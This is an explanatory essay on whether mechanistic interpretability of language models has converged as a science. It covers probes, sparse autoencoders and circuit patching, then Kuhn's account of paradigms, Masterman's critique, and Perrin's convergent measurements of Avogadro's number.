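# Has Mechanistic Interpretability Converged on Shared Exemplars and Methods?

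## What do probes, features and circuits each tell us?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets the weights through repeated small corrections on data, but they don't write the resulting program. Researchers in this field try to recover that program by measuring and altering the numbers inside the trained network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

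Mechanistic interpretability took shape around 2020 in work on image-recognition networks and now deals mostly with language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a chosen property from a network's internal state. Others break that state down into features, the properties that a network supposedly represents. Still others trace circuits, small parts of a network that produce one behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the field has settled into a common science, and the dispute mixes a social question (do researchers accept the same results and tools?) with an empirical one (do independent methods give the same answer about the same network?). The two questions need separate evidence, because researchers could all accept a tool that gives a different answer each time someone runs it.

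### One sentence inside a transformer

Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a capable language model continues with "Mary". This small task takes some computation because the model has to pick the name of the person who isn't giving the drink.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, here fourteen, one for each word and one for the comma. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, $d$ is 768. A stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, then revises the vectors one layer at a time. A layer's *activations* are the numbers the network computes there for a given input.

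A layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* move information between positions. At the final "to", a head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, so a head with nearly all its weight on "Mary" copies something about Mary to the end of the sentence. The *MLP block* (short for multi-layer perceptron) then passes the vector at each position separately through two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

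Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there before:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output is added. This running sum is the *residual stream*. (The equation omits a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final "to" by another matrix to give each token in its vocabulary a score. A convenient measure of success on the example is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

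*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that the additive form lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. If each step mixed everything together, it would be much harder to tell which part did what.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose someone wants to know whether the activation at the final "to" carries the fact that the recipient was the first person named. They write a few thousand sentences on the pattern of the example. In half of them the recipient comes first, as Mary does here, and those get the label $z = 1$. In the other half the recipient comes second, and those get $z = 0$. They run the network on each sentence, save the activation $h$ at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

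$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$ and leaves the network's weights unchanged. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the property can be read from that layer along $w$, a direction in activation space.

Probing tests what information an activation contains, and a probe succeeds if its accuracy on new examples beats a fair baseline. A fair baseline is hard to choose. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines an experimenter who gets a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. The score also depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, so a powerful enough probe may have learned the task by itself.

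Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure that risk. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must sort words into 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can score well on this task only by memorising each word's category. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the more powerful one could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as grammar. ELMo's first layer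 had slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solver is a pure memoriser. Belinkov reports that they also recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information an activation contains. I think the disagreement is about what the probe is for, since a powerful probe is right for testing whether information is there at all and a simple one for testing whether it is easy to extract. Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them by shuffling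 the true labels among activations at the same position, and reports positive selectivity for all 50 probes at its main layers.

A larger problem is that even a selective probe can read information the model does not use. Later layers respond to an activation through fixed matrices. If $u$ is a direction for which every such matrix $W$ gives $Wu = 0$, then changing the activation along $u$ changes nothing downstream. Training can still set the probe's weight vector $w$ to $u$, and the probe will then read whatever is encoded along $u$ with perfect accuracy. In the example, the activation at "to" may well encode the fact that the scene is a store, and a probe may find it, though it has little bearing on whether the model predicts Mary or John.

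In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text, uses information about a property. They deleted the information and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. To delete it, they fitted a linear classifier for the property and removed the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with a new classifier until no linear classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

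A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the same answer. Deleting this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0 per cent before and 94.2 per cent after. A probe could also identify coarse part of speech with 92.3 per cent accuracy, but deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions only lowered it to 89.7 per cent, so the drop came mostly from removing the particular directions that encoded part of speech.

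Some of the other results are harder to interpret. For grammatical dependency labels, accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but the procedure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions by then, and removing 738 random dimensions also cut accuracy to 12.3 per cent. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but this is weak evidence because they tested only six properties. Still, the phrase result alone shows that a probe can read information at a layer without the model using it from that layer on. BERT may have already used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

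Belinkov describes a complementary experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from those models' activations.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the properties that researchers chose to test for. In work on features, researchers instead try to use the network's activations to list what it represents, without choosing labels in advance.

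Researchers disagree about what a *feature* is. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in behaviour. These are different kinds of thing, and only the second definition requires causal influence. In practice, most researchers look for directions. They treat a feature as a property of the input that the network represents along some direction $\phi$, and they use the size of the activation along $\phi$ to measure how strongly the property is present.

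The natural first guess was one feature per neuron, a neuron being a single unit of the network and so a single coordinate of an activation. Often it fails. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. In 768 dimensions only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more fit if they may be slightly off. The price is interference. Suppose two features of unit length have directions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ with $\phi_1 \cdot \phi_2 = 0.1$, and the activation is $h = \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2$. Then reading the activation along $\phi_1$ gives

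$$\phi_1 \cdot h = \alpha_1 + 0.1\,\alpha_2$$

so a tenth of one feature leaks into the reading of the other. If only a few features are active at once, the leaks stay small and the network comes out ahead.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that the usual extraction methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding such features is therefore poor evidence for superposition.

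The main extraction tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of coefficients $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With a dictionary eight times as large as the activation, GPT-2 small's 768 numbers become 6,144 coefficients. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its direction. Training minimises, averaged over many activations,

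$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want few active latents, but the number of active latents has no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum instead. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking every coefficient and enlarging the decoder's columns to compensate, so designers usually fix each column's length at one. Even then, the penalty pushes coefficients below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

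A latent doesn't come with a meaning, so a person or another language model collects the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. In the example, an SAE might have a latent that is active on the second "John" and, in other texts, on any name that has already occurred. Its label would then be "repeated name".

The object here is the content of an activation, all of it at once. Success has several measures, and they can come apart. One is how well the network still predicts text when $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$:

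$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

$L$ is the network's prediction error, and the ablated version replaces the activation with something uninformative, such as zeros. A value of 1 means that using the reconstruction does not increase the error. Other measures are sparsity and whether people can interpret the latents. An SAE could score well on all of these even if the network does not use its latents, and according to Barez and colleagues, better sparsity and reconstruction scores do not reliably improve results in later applications. To check a latent's influence, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the activation and see whether the output shifts in the expected way. Such a shift shows influence, but the change to the activation may also disturb other features or work through a route the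 network does not normally use.

Even an influential, well-labelled latent does not show the computation that produces or uses it. Rai and colleagues point out that studying features does not explain how the network extracts them from the input, how they interact, or how they lead to a behaviour. For example, knowing that "repeated name" is active at the second "John" does not explain how the model gets from there to "Mary".

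### Circuits

Researchers study circuits to fill that gap. They can represent a network's computation on an input as a graph, with components as nodes and arrows showing how information flows between them. A *circuit* is a small part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers differ over what counts as a node. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines circuits as features joined by weights, but many of the best-known circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of attention heads for sentences like the Mary and John example.

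To find out which nodes matter, researchers intervene. The bluntest way is *ablation*: set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see how far performance falls. *Activation patching* is more precise, because it puts in a value from a different run of the same network. For the example it goes like this:

1. Run the network on the clean sentence, which ends "John gave a drink to", and save every activation. The measure (score of "Mary" minus score of "John") comes out at, say, +3.
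2. Run it on a corrupted sentence that differs in one word and ends "Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the measure comes out at −3.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but at one attention head swap in the activation saved from the clean run. Let everything after that head compute as usual.
4. Measure again. If the result is +1.5, the swap has restored 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs.

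In general,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which here is 0.75 (the numbers are invented). Repeating the swap for every head and position gives a map of where the information that decides the answer passes through. The fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes meaningless when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same.

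The result depends on the choice of corrupted sentence. When only the giver changes, both sentences have the same two names at the start, so a swap mostly moves information about who is giving. Had the corrupted sentence been about Anna and Peter, the swap would also have moved information about the names, and different heads might have shown an effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list this dependence and the dependence on the chosen measure among the reasons to treat the method as part of the evidence.

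Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole. They ablate it to check whether the behaviour breaks (necessity), then ablate everything else to check whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). A circuit's *faithfulness* is how well it alone reproduces what the full network does. The approach succeeds when it finds a small, faithful pathway for one behaviour. Strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve because networks often have several routes to the same output.

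Networks also compensate for damage, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with zebra finches: abruptly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only deficits from which they recover. Someone who ran only the abrupt experiment would misjudge the region's role. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head, later components can make up part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured change therefore reflects both the head's contribution and the rest of the network's response.

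Patching can show that a head matters without showing what it does. A recovery of 0.75 is equally consistent with a head that carries the name "Mary", "not John" or "the first of the two names". A circuit also covers only the behaviour that someone chose to define, usually the prediction of a single token. A circuit that is faithful on a thousand sentences about stores and drinks may not be faithful on a sentence with three people in it.

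### One thing, several levels, or rivals?

The approaches overlap. A probe's $w$ is a direction in activation space, and each SAE latent has such a direction too. Researchers sometimes add $w$ to activations to change a model's behaviour. In some newer circuits, the nodes are SAE latents. Hu and colleagues say that the approaches "are not mutually exclusive" and that they describe computation at different scales and in different forms.

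That is probably right, but it is a weak claim about what is possible. Descriptions at different scales fit together when there is a rule for deriving one from the other, as physicists can derive the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Without such a rule, "different levels" may just describe results that nobody has compared.

Suppose all the methods succeed on the Mary and John sentence. A probe detects "the recipient was named first" along a direction $w$, an SAE has a latent with direction $\phi$ that is active in the same sentences, and patching identifies a head. If these are the same thing, the head's output points along $\phi$, $\phi$ lies close to $w$, and deleting any of them harms the answer equally. If they are descriptions at different levels, several heads may write a property that a dozen latents jointly represent, but a rule must still translate one description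 into another and predict the effect of an intervention. A probe shows only that information is present, so no circuit can contradict it. The descriptions conflict only when each is meant to describe what the network uses and they predict different outcomes for the same intervention.

Researchers can study the same behaviour in the same network with a probe, an SAE and circuit analysis. The resulting direction, latents and circuit could be one mechanism found three times, descriptions of one mechanism at different levels that researchers can translate between, or competing claims about what the network uses.

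## What did Kuhn think a mature science has?

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, thought that most sciences began with researchers studying one subject by several methods, with no agreed way to compare the results. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he tried to explain how they moved past this stage.

In Kuhn's account, a field matures when its members come to rely on the same concrete piece of solved research, which he called a *paradigm*. They can then stop arguing about foundations and do *normal science*, detailed puzzle-solving that takes those foundations for granted. Sometimes they find an *anomaly*, a result that their approach should explain but can't. If serious anomalies accumulate, people lose confidence in the paradigm and may replace it, which Kuhn called a *scientific revolution*. For a young field,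 the relevant part of this account is the earlier stage, before there is a consensus to overthrow.

### Optics before Newton, electricity before Franklin

Between antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century, no account of light won general acceptance. Some writers held that light was particles given off by bodies. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still others thought the eye emitted something that interacted with the medium. Each school focused on the optical effects its theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later.

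These people did useful work, and Newton drew on it. But no writer could assume that readers shared any basic beliefs, so each started from the foundations and chose fairly freely which experiments to discuss. They often wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn concluded that they were scientists but that their combined output was "something less than science".

Newton's *Opticks* gave optics its first widely accepted paradigm. It taught eighteenth-century physicists that light consists of material particles, and they looked for the pressure that such particles should exert on solid bodies. Nineteenth-century physicists decided that light was a wave, and twentieth-century physicists replaced that view with photons. So a field can reach consensus on a theory and do good research based on that consensus, even if it later gives up the theory.

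Kuhn's other main case is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. Those who treated attraction as basic explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying the newly discovered effect of conduction. Those who gave attraction and repulsion equal standing had just as much trouble with conduction. A third group started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors, but struggled to explain many cases of attraction and repulsion. Theory even affected which facts people wrote down. Bits of chaff fly to a rubbed glass rod and then bounce off it, but early writers almost always left the bounce out of their catalogues of electrical effects because it seemed mechanical.

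The fluid theorists thought it might be possible to bottle electricity, an idea that the others had little reason to try. In the 1740s at least two investigators independently produced the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores enough charge to give a person a violent shock. The jar charges well only when its outside is connected to the ground, for instance through the hand of the person holding it. This was strange even to the fluid theorists, who would have expected insulating the jar to keep the fluid in.

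Benjamin Franklin worked on this problem almost from the start of his electrical research. He proposed that the fluid cannot pass through glass but can act across it. Fluid added to the inside of the jar drives an equal amount off the outer surface and into the ground, leaving too much on one side and too little on the other. A wire that joins the two sides lets the fluid flow back all at once. Kuhn considered this explanation the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, although the theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies, both short of fluid, repel each other. According to Kuhn, a paradigm has to look better than its competitors, but it never explains everything.

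The rival schools then faded. Franklin reported that Nollet, the leading electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself become the last of his school, apart from one pupil. Electricians found few new kinds of effect in the half-century after 1740, but their research changed a great deal. Earlier experimenters had measured electrical attraction with pan balances and found no consistent pattern. By Coulomb's time, electricians believed that every particle of the electric fluid acted on every other at a distance, so the force between point charges was the one they could expect to follow a simple law. Coulomb designed an apparatus to measure that force and found that it falls with the square of the distance, as several of his contemporaries had predicted.

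### Achievements that others can work from

Kuhn calls an achievement a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of people away from rival ways of working and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. Franklin's theory of electricity won over electricians from other schools and left Coulomb's generation with forces to measure. Kuhn compares a paradigm to a judge's decision in common law, which later judges apply and refine in new cases. He contrasts it with a table of Latin verb endings, which pupils simply copy.

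The problems that remain are puzzles in a strict sense. People working on a puzzle can assume it has a solution, so if they fail, they blame their own lack of ingenuity. Kuhn's counterexample is a jigsaw with pieces taken at random from two boxes, which can't test anyone's skill because it may have no solution. For the same reason, finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle, even if it is far more important than any puzzle.

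A puzzle also has rules about what counts as solving it. A child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a pretty picture, with some of them face down, hasn't solved the jigsaw. Kuhn's scientific example is someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. The builder has to show, from established optical theory, that the numbers the instrument gives for the lines of a spectrum are the wavelengths that appear in the theory. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the builder has measured nothing.

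Students learn these standards mostly by working through solved problems, which Kuhn later called *exemplars*. They often report that they understood every word of a chapter and then could not do the exercises. What they lack is the ability to see a new problem as like one they have already met. Kuhn illustrates this with a chain of results in mechanics:

1. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope to its original height, whatever the steepness. He learned to see the ball as like a pendulum with its whole weight at one point.
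2. Huygens wanted to analyse a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out. He imagined it as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined by bonds that he could release in mid-swing. After release each point would rise on its own, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen.
3. Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to water leaving a hole in a tank. He set the fall of the water's centre of gravity equal to the rise it would have if each particle went on upward alone.

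A simplified version of the last step shows how much work the analogy does. Let a small mass $m$ of water leave through a hole at depth $h$ in a tank so wide that the rest of the water, of total mass $M$, hardly moves. The level drops slightly, as if the mass $m$ had gone from the surface to the hole, so the centre of gravity falls by $mh/M$. Water leaving at speed $v$ could rise by $v^2/2g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and this would lift the centre of gravity by $mv^2/2gM$. Setting the two equal gives

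$$v = \sqrt{2gh}$$

All three men used the same law, usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn argued that this sentence is nearly useless to someone who hasn't seen the problems. People learned what counted as a descent or an ascent from the worked cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of an exemplar in a research tradition: it suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and it sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. Kuhn's own 1969 list has the same first two items, but its last is a guarantee that a clever enough researcher will succeed. The two versions are close in practice, because researchers who share no standard for a solution can't tell whether a failure is due to the person, the method or the question.

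### The correction of 1969

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely in 1962, and in a 1969 postscript he separated its two main meanings. The broader meaning is everything a scientific community shares, which he renamed the *disciplinary matrix*. It includes formulas such as $f = ma$, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as accuracy and simplicity. It also includes exemplars, which are the narrower meaning of "paradigm" and the one Kuhn thought most important.

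The Postscript also corrects the account of how a science matures, though popular uses of Kuhn tend to miss this. In the 1962 text, Kuhn described a "pre-paradigm" period, as if a young field had no paradigm and then acquired one. In 1969 he wrote that every scientific community has a paradigm, including the competing schools of an immature field. At maturity, the paradigm becomes one that lets members identify puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions, and assures them that skill will lead to success.

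This makes it harder to show that a field is mature. Favourite results, a preferred technique and a common vocabulary show only that a group of researchers exists. The fluid theorists had all of these before Franklin. Better evidence would be that the shared results let people across the field get on with solving problems they all recognise.

Kuhn also insisted that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, not to a subject. For long periods, for example, neither heat nor the theory of matter belonged exclusively to one community. He admitted that his original definition was circular, because a paradigm was what a community shared and a community was the people who shared a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, from conferences, circulated drafts, correspondence and citations, and only then asking what its members have in common. He expected such groups to have perhaps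 a hundred members, sometimes far fewer.

### How much disagreement maturity allows

The philosopher Karl Popper objected that the history of science doesn't fit the picture of one ruling theory at a time. He pointed out that at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity: that it was continuous, that it was made of atoms, and some combination of the two. His objection appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 volume that grew out of a conference on Kuhn's work.

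In the Postscript, Kuhn accepted the history behind objections of this kind but denied that it counted against him. He argued that until about 1920 many communities used theories of matter as tools, but no single community was responsible for them. Even the members of one community needn't agree about such a theory, because how much they have to agree on depends on what they do.

His example is the chemists of the early nineteenth century. John Dalton's atomic theory gave them quantitative tools. One was the law of constant proportions, by which water always contains about eight grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. Another was the law of multiple proportions. Twelve grams of carbon combine with sixteen grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide and with thirty-two to make carbon dioxide, so the amounts of oxygen are in the simple ratio of one to two. With these laws and a table of combining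 weights, chemists could analyse compounds and check each other's analyses. Chemists who did this every day still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist.

Something similar happened in electricity after Franklin. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians remained divided over this for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart and treated them as equivalent. Both disputes were about what ultimately exists, yet they made little difference to how anyone did or judged an experiment. Before Franklin, by contrast, the electrical schools disagreed about which effects needed explaining.

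### Incommensurability and the no-overlap rule

Kuhn called two ways of doing science *incommensurable* when they lack a common measure for comparison, which can make disagreements between them hard even to state. He first met this difficulty when reading Aristotle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* describes a summer day in 1947 when he was struggling with Aristotle's writings on motion. They made sense to him only once he stopped reading them with Newton's concepts in mind.

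The Postscript traces the problem to exemplars. Scientists learn from worked examples to group some things together and keep others apart, usually without being able to state the criteria. During a revolution, some of these groupings change while the words stay the same. Two scientists may then apply "planet" or "element" to different things and be unable to resolve the difference by exchanging definitions, because neither learned the word from a definition.

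Popper thought that Kuhn had exaggerated the difficulty of communicating across frameworks into an impossibility. People do learn very different languages, he argued, and rival frameworks can always be compared critically. But in the Postscript, Kuhn wrote that the two sides can communicate by working out which terms cause the trouble, learning how the other side uses them, and becoming translators. He still denied that they have a neutral language for stating both theories, or a procedure that would force everyone to choose the same theory.

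Kuhn later sharpened the idea, notably in his 1990 lecture *The Road since Structure*. Under his *no-overlap* rule, two kinds in the same classification may share members only if one kind contains the other. Dogs and mammals may overlap because every dog is a mammal, but dogs and cats may not. This is because people base predictions on kinds, and they would have conflicting expectations of an animal that was both a dog and a cat.

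Planets show how two classifications can break the rule. Astronomers before Copernicus counted seven: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth, which made six. The two kinds share five members, but each has members the other lacks. An astronomer therefore can't add Copernicus's planets to the old classification as another kind, because Mars would belong to both, and the two kinds carry different expectations about what it orbits. The astronomer can learn both systems and explain either at length, but can't translate between them term for term.

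Kuhn worked out the rule mainly for theories that succeeded one another. Applying it to rival approaches of the same period, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, extends his use of it, but not by much, since in 1962 he was already calling the competing schools of young sciences incommensurable.

### Masterman's criticism

The best-known complaint about Kuhn's term "paradigm" came from Margaret Masterman, an admirer who worked in the computer sciences at the Cambridge Language Research Unit. She counted at least twenty-one senses of the word in the 1962 book. *The Nature of a Paradigm*, her chapter in the same 1970 volume, sorts them into three groups. In some passages a paradigm is a whole view of the world, in others a set of scientific habits or a recognised achievement, and in others a concrete device such as a textbook, a tool or an analogy.

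Masterman argued that the concrete device has to come first, because people can't solve puzzles with a world view. In her account, a new science starts with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to the field, and the formal theory nearly always comes later. The Leyden jar fits this account fairly well, though the people who made the jar already had a rough theory of electricity as a fluid.

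She also thought that Kuhn had run together different conditions under the heading of pre-paradigm science. In *non-paradigm* science there is no working technique, people collect whatever facts lie to hand, and the result is hard to tell from philosophy. *Multiple-paradigm* science has too many paradigms. Each technique defines its own sub-field, and within it researchers solve puzzles and make real, sometimes quite advanced progress. But every sub-field is narrower than the subject people set out to understand, and the techniques define the basic terms in ways that clash, so arguments about fundamentals go on and progress stays local. Masterman thought that psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences were all in this state. It ends when someone finds a deeper though cruder paradigm, and the others either collapse or attach themselves to it. (She kept a further term, *dual-paradigm*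 science, for the period just before a revolution, when two paradigms compete.)

Masterman conceded that, under this scheme, she could tell a new line of research from a whole new science only in hindsight. She also warned that normal science can set in too early, when researchers follow a fashion and copy one another without checking whether the technique suits the subject. She thought computers made this easier. Copying is therefore ambiguous evidence, since researchers may imitate a fashionable mistake as well as a good exemplar.

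### Five tests

Kuhn never wrote a checklist for maturity, but his account yields five tests that someone could apply to a living field:

1. The field has one community instead of several schools. An observer should find the groups from their meetings, drafts and citations before asking what they believe. Groups that use different tools are not yet rival schools, because schools in Kuhn's sense approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints.
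2. Researchers use worked results as models. Citing or admiring a result isn't enough. They have to solve a new problem by treating it as like the old one, as Huygens did with Galileo's pendulum, and since every school has exemplars of its own, people from different schools have to work from the same ones.
3. The field has puzzles with an agreed standard of solution. Its members can tell a finished piece of work from an unfinished one, and when an attempt fails they doubt the attempt before they doubt the question.
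4. Researchers no longer reargue the foundations in order to get their work done. The field may still have disputes like the one over atoms, provided that people on both sides run and judge experiments in the same way.
5. Researchers can translate the field's classifications into one another. Two techniques may sort the same cases differently, as long as there is a rule for getting from one set of categories to the other and the predictions survive the conversion. If two categories partly overlap, neither contains the other, and each supports predictions that conflict with the other's, the field fails.

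The first four tests measure agreement among researchers. The fifth comes closer to measuring agreement among methods, because checking whether a translation works requires applying both classifications to the same cases. The result of every test depends on the size of the group being tested. Researchers who use a single technique might pass all five among themselves while the wider field fails most of them, and that field would be doing multiple-paradigm science in Masterman's sense.

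## What would count as evidence of convergence?

Researchers can share a method without getting the same answers from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from brain imaging, where different groups reached different results from the same dataset on the same question. Researchers can also keep disagreeing after different methods give similar results. In 1883 Lord Kelvin pointed out that four lines of reasoning, based on light, contact electricity, capillary attraction and the kinetic theory of gases, gave roughly the same size for molecules. Scientists kept arguing about whether molecules exist for about another twenty-five years.

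The argument ended when very different experiments began to give the same number, and the case became a famous precedent for agreement among methods.

### Perrin and the number of molecules

Avogadro's number, $N$, is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Nineteenth-century chemists knew the relative weights of atoms, but they needed $N$ to find the weight of a single atom. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1926) recalled that calculations from the viscosity of gases had put $N$ between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². He thought these calculations were unconvincing because they assumed, for instance, that molecules are spheres, and because they relied on uncertain hypotheses. He thought people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same values.

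One of Perrin's own methods started from grains visible under a microscope. Tiny grains in water jiggle constantly, which physicists call Brownian motion. Perrin supposed that each grain would behave like a very large gas molecule. If so, the grains should be scarcer higher up in the water, just as air is thinner on a mountain than at sea level.

If there are $n$ grains per unit of volume, the gas law gives their pressure as $P = nRT/N$, where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. The difference in pressure across a thin layer of thickness $dh$ has to support the grains inside it, so $dP = -nw\,dh$, where $w$ is the weight of one grain minus its buoyancy. Combining the two equations gives

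$$\frac{dn}{n} = -\frac{Nw}{RT}\,dh, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{RT}{wh}\ln\frac{n_0}{n_h}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_h$ are the counts at two levels a height $h$ apart. An experimenter can measure every quantity on the right-hand side. For example, if a grain weighs 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water at 20 °C and the count halves every 30 micrometres, then $N$ is about 69 × 10²².

Radioactivity provided a method that had almost nothing in common with this one. Rutherford and Geiger counted the helium atoms that radium emits, about 34 billion per gram every second. Boltwood and Rutherford measured the volume of helium gas produced, equivalent to 39 cubic millimetres per gram a year. A gram-molecule of helium fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so scaling a year's count up to that volume gives about 62 × 10²² atoms.

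In *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, Coko counts thirteen procedures for determining Avogadro's number in Perrin's argument. Three were Perrin's own, based on the height distribution, displacement and rotation of Brownian grains. The values Perrin listed in 1913 range from 60 to 75 × 10²². Many philosophers have taken this agreement to demonstrate that molecules are real, since it would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence.

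The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks this misreads what Perrin did. Perrin assumed that fluids consist of particles. He mostly modelled molecules as hard elastic spheres, although other physicists had already shown that this model was wrong. Each procedure also measures $N$ only relative to the theory. For example, counting grains at two heights gives a number of molecules only if one already assumes that grains behave like gas molecules.

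Van Fraassen argues that Perrin completed the *empirical grounding* of the theory. Empirical grounding has two requirements, which go back to the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Determinability means that measurements, interpreted using the theory, can determine the value of every significant quantity in it. Concordance means that different ways of determining a value give the same result.

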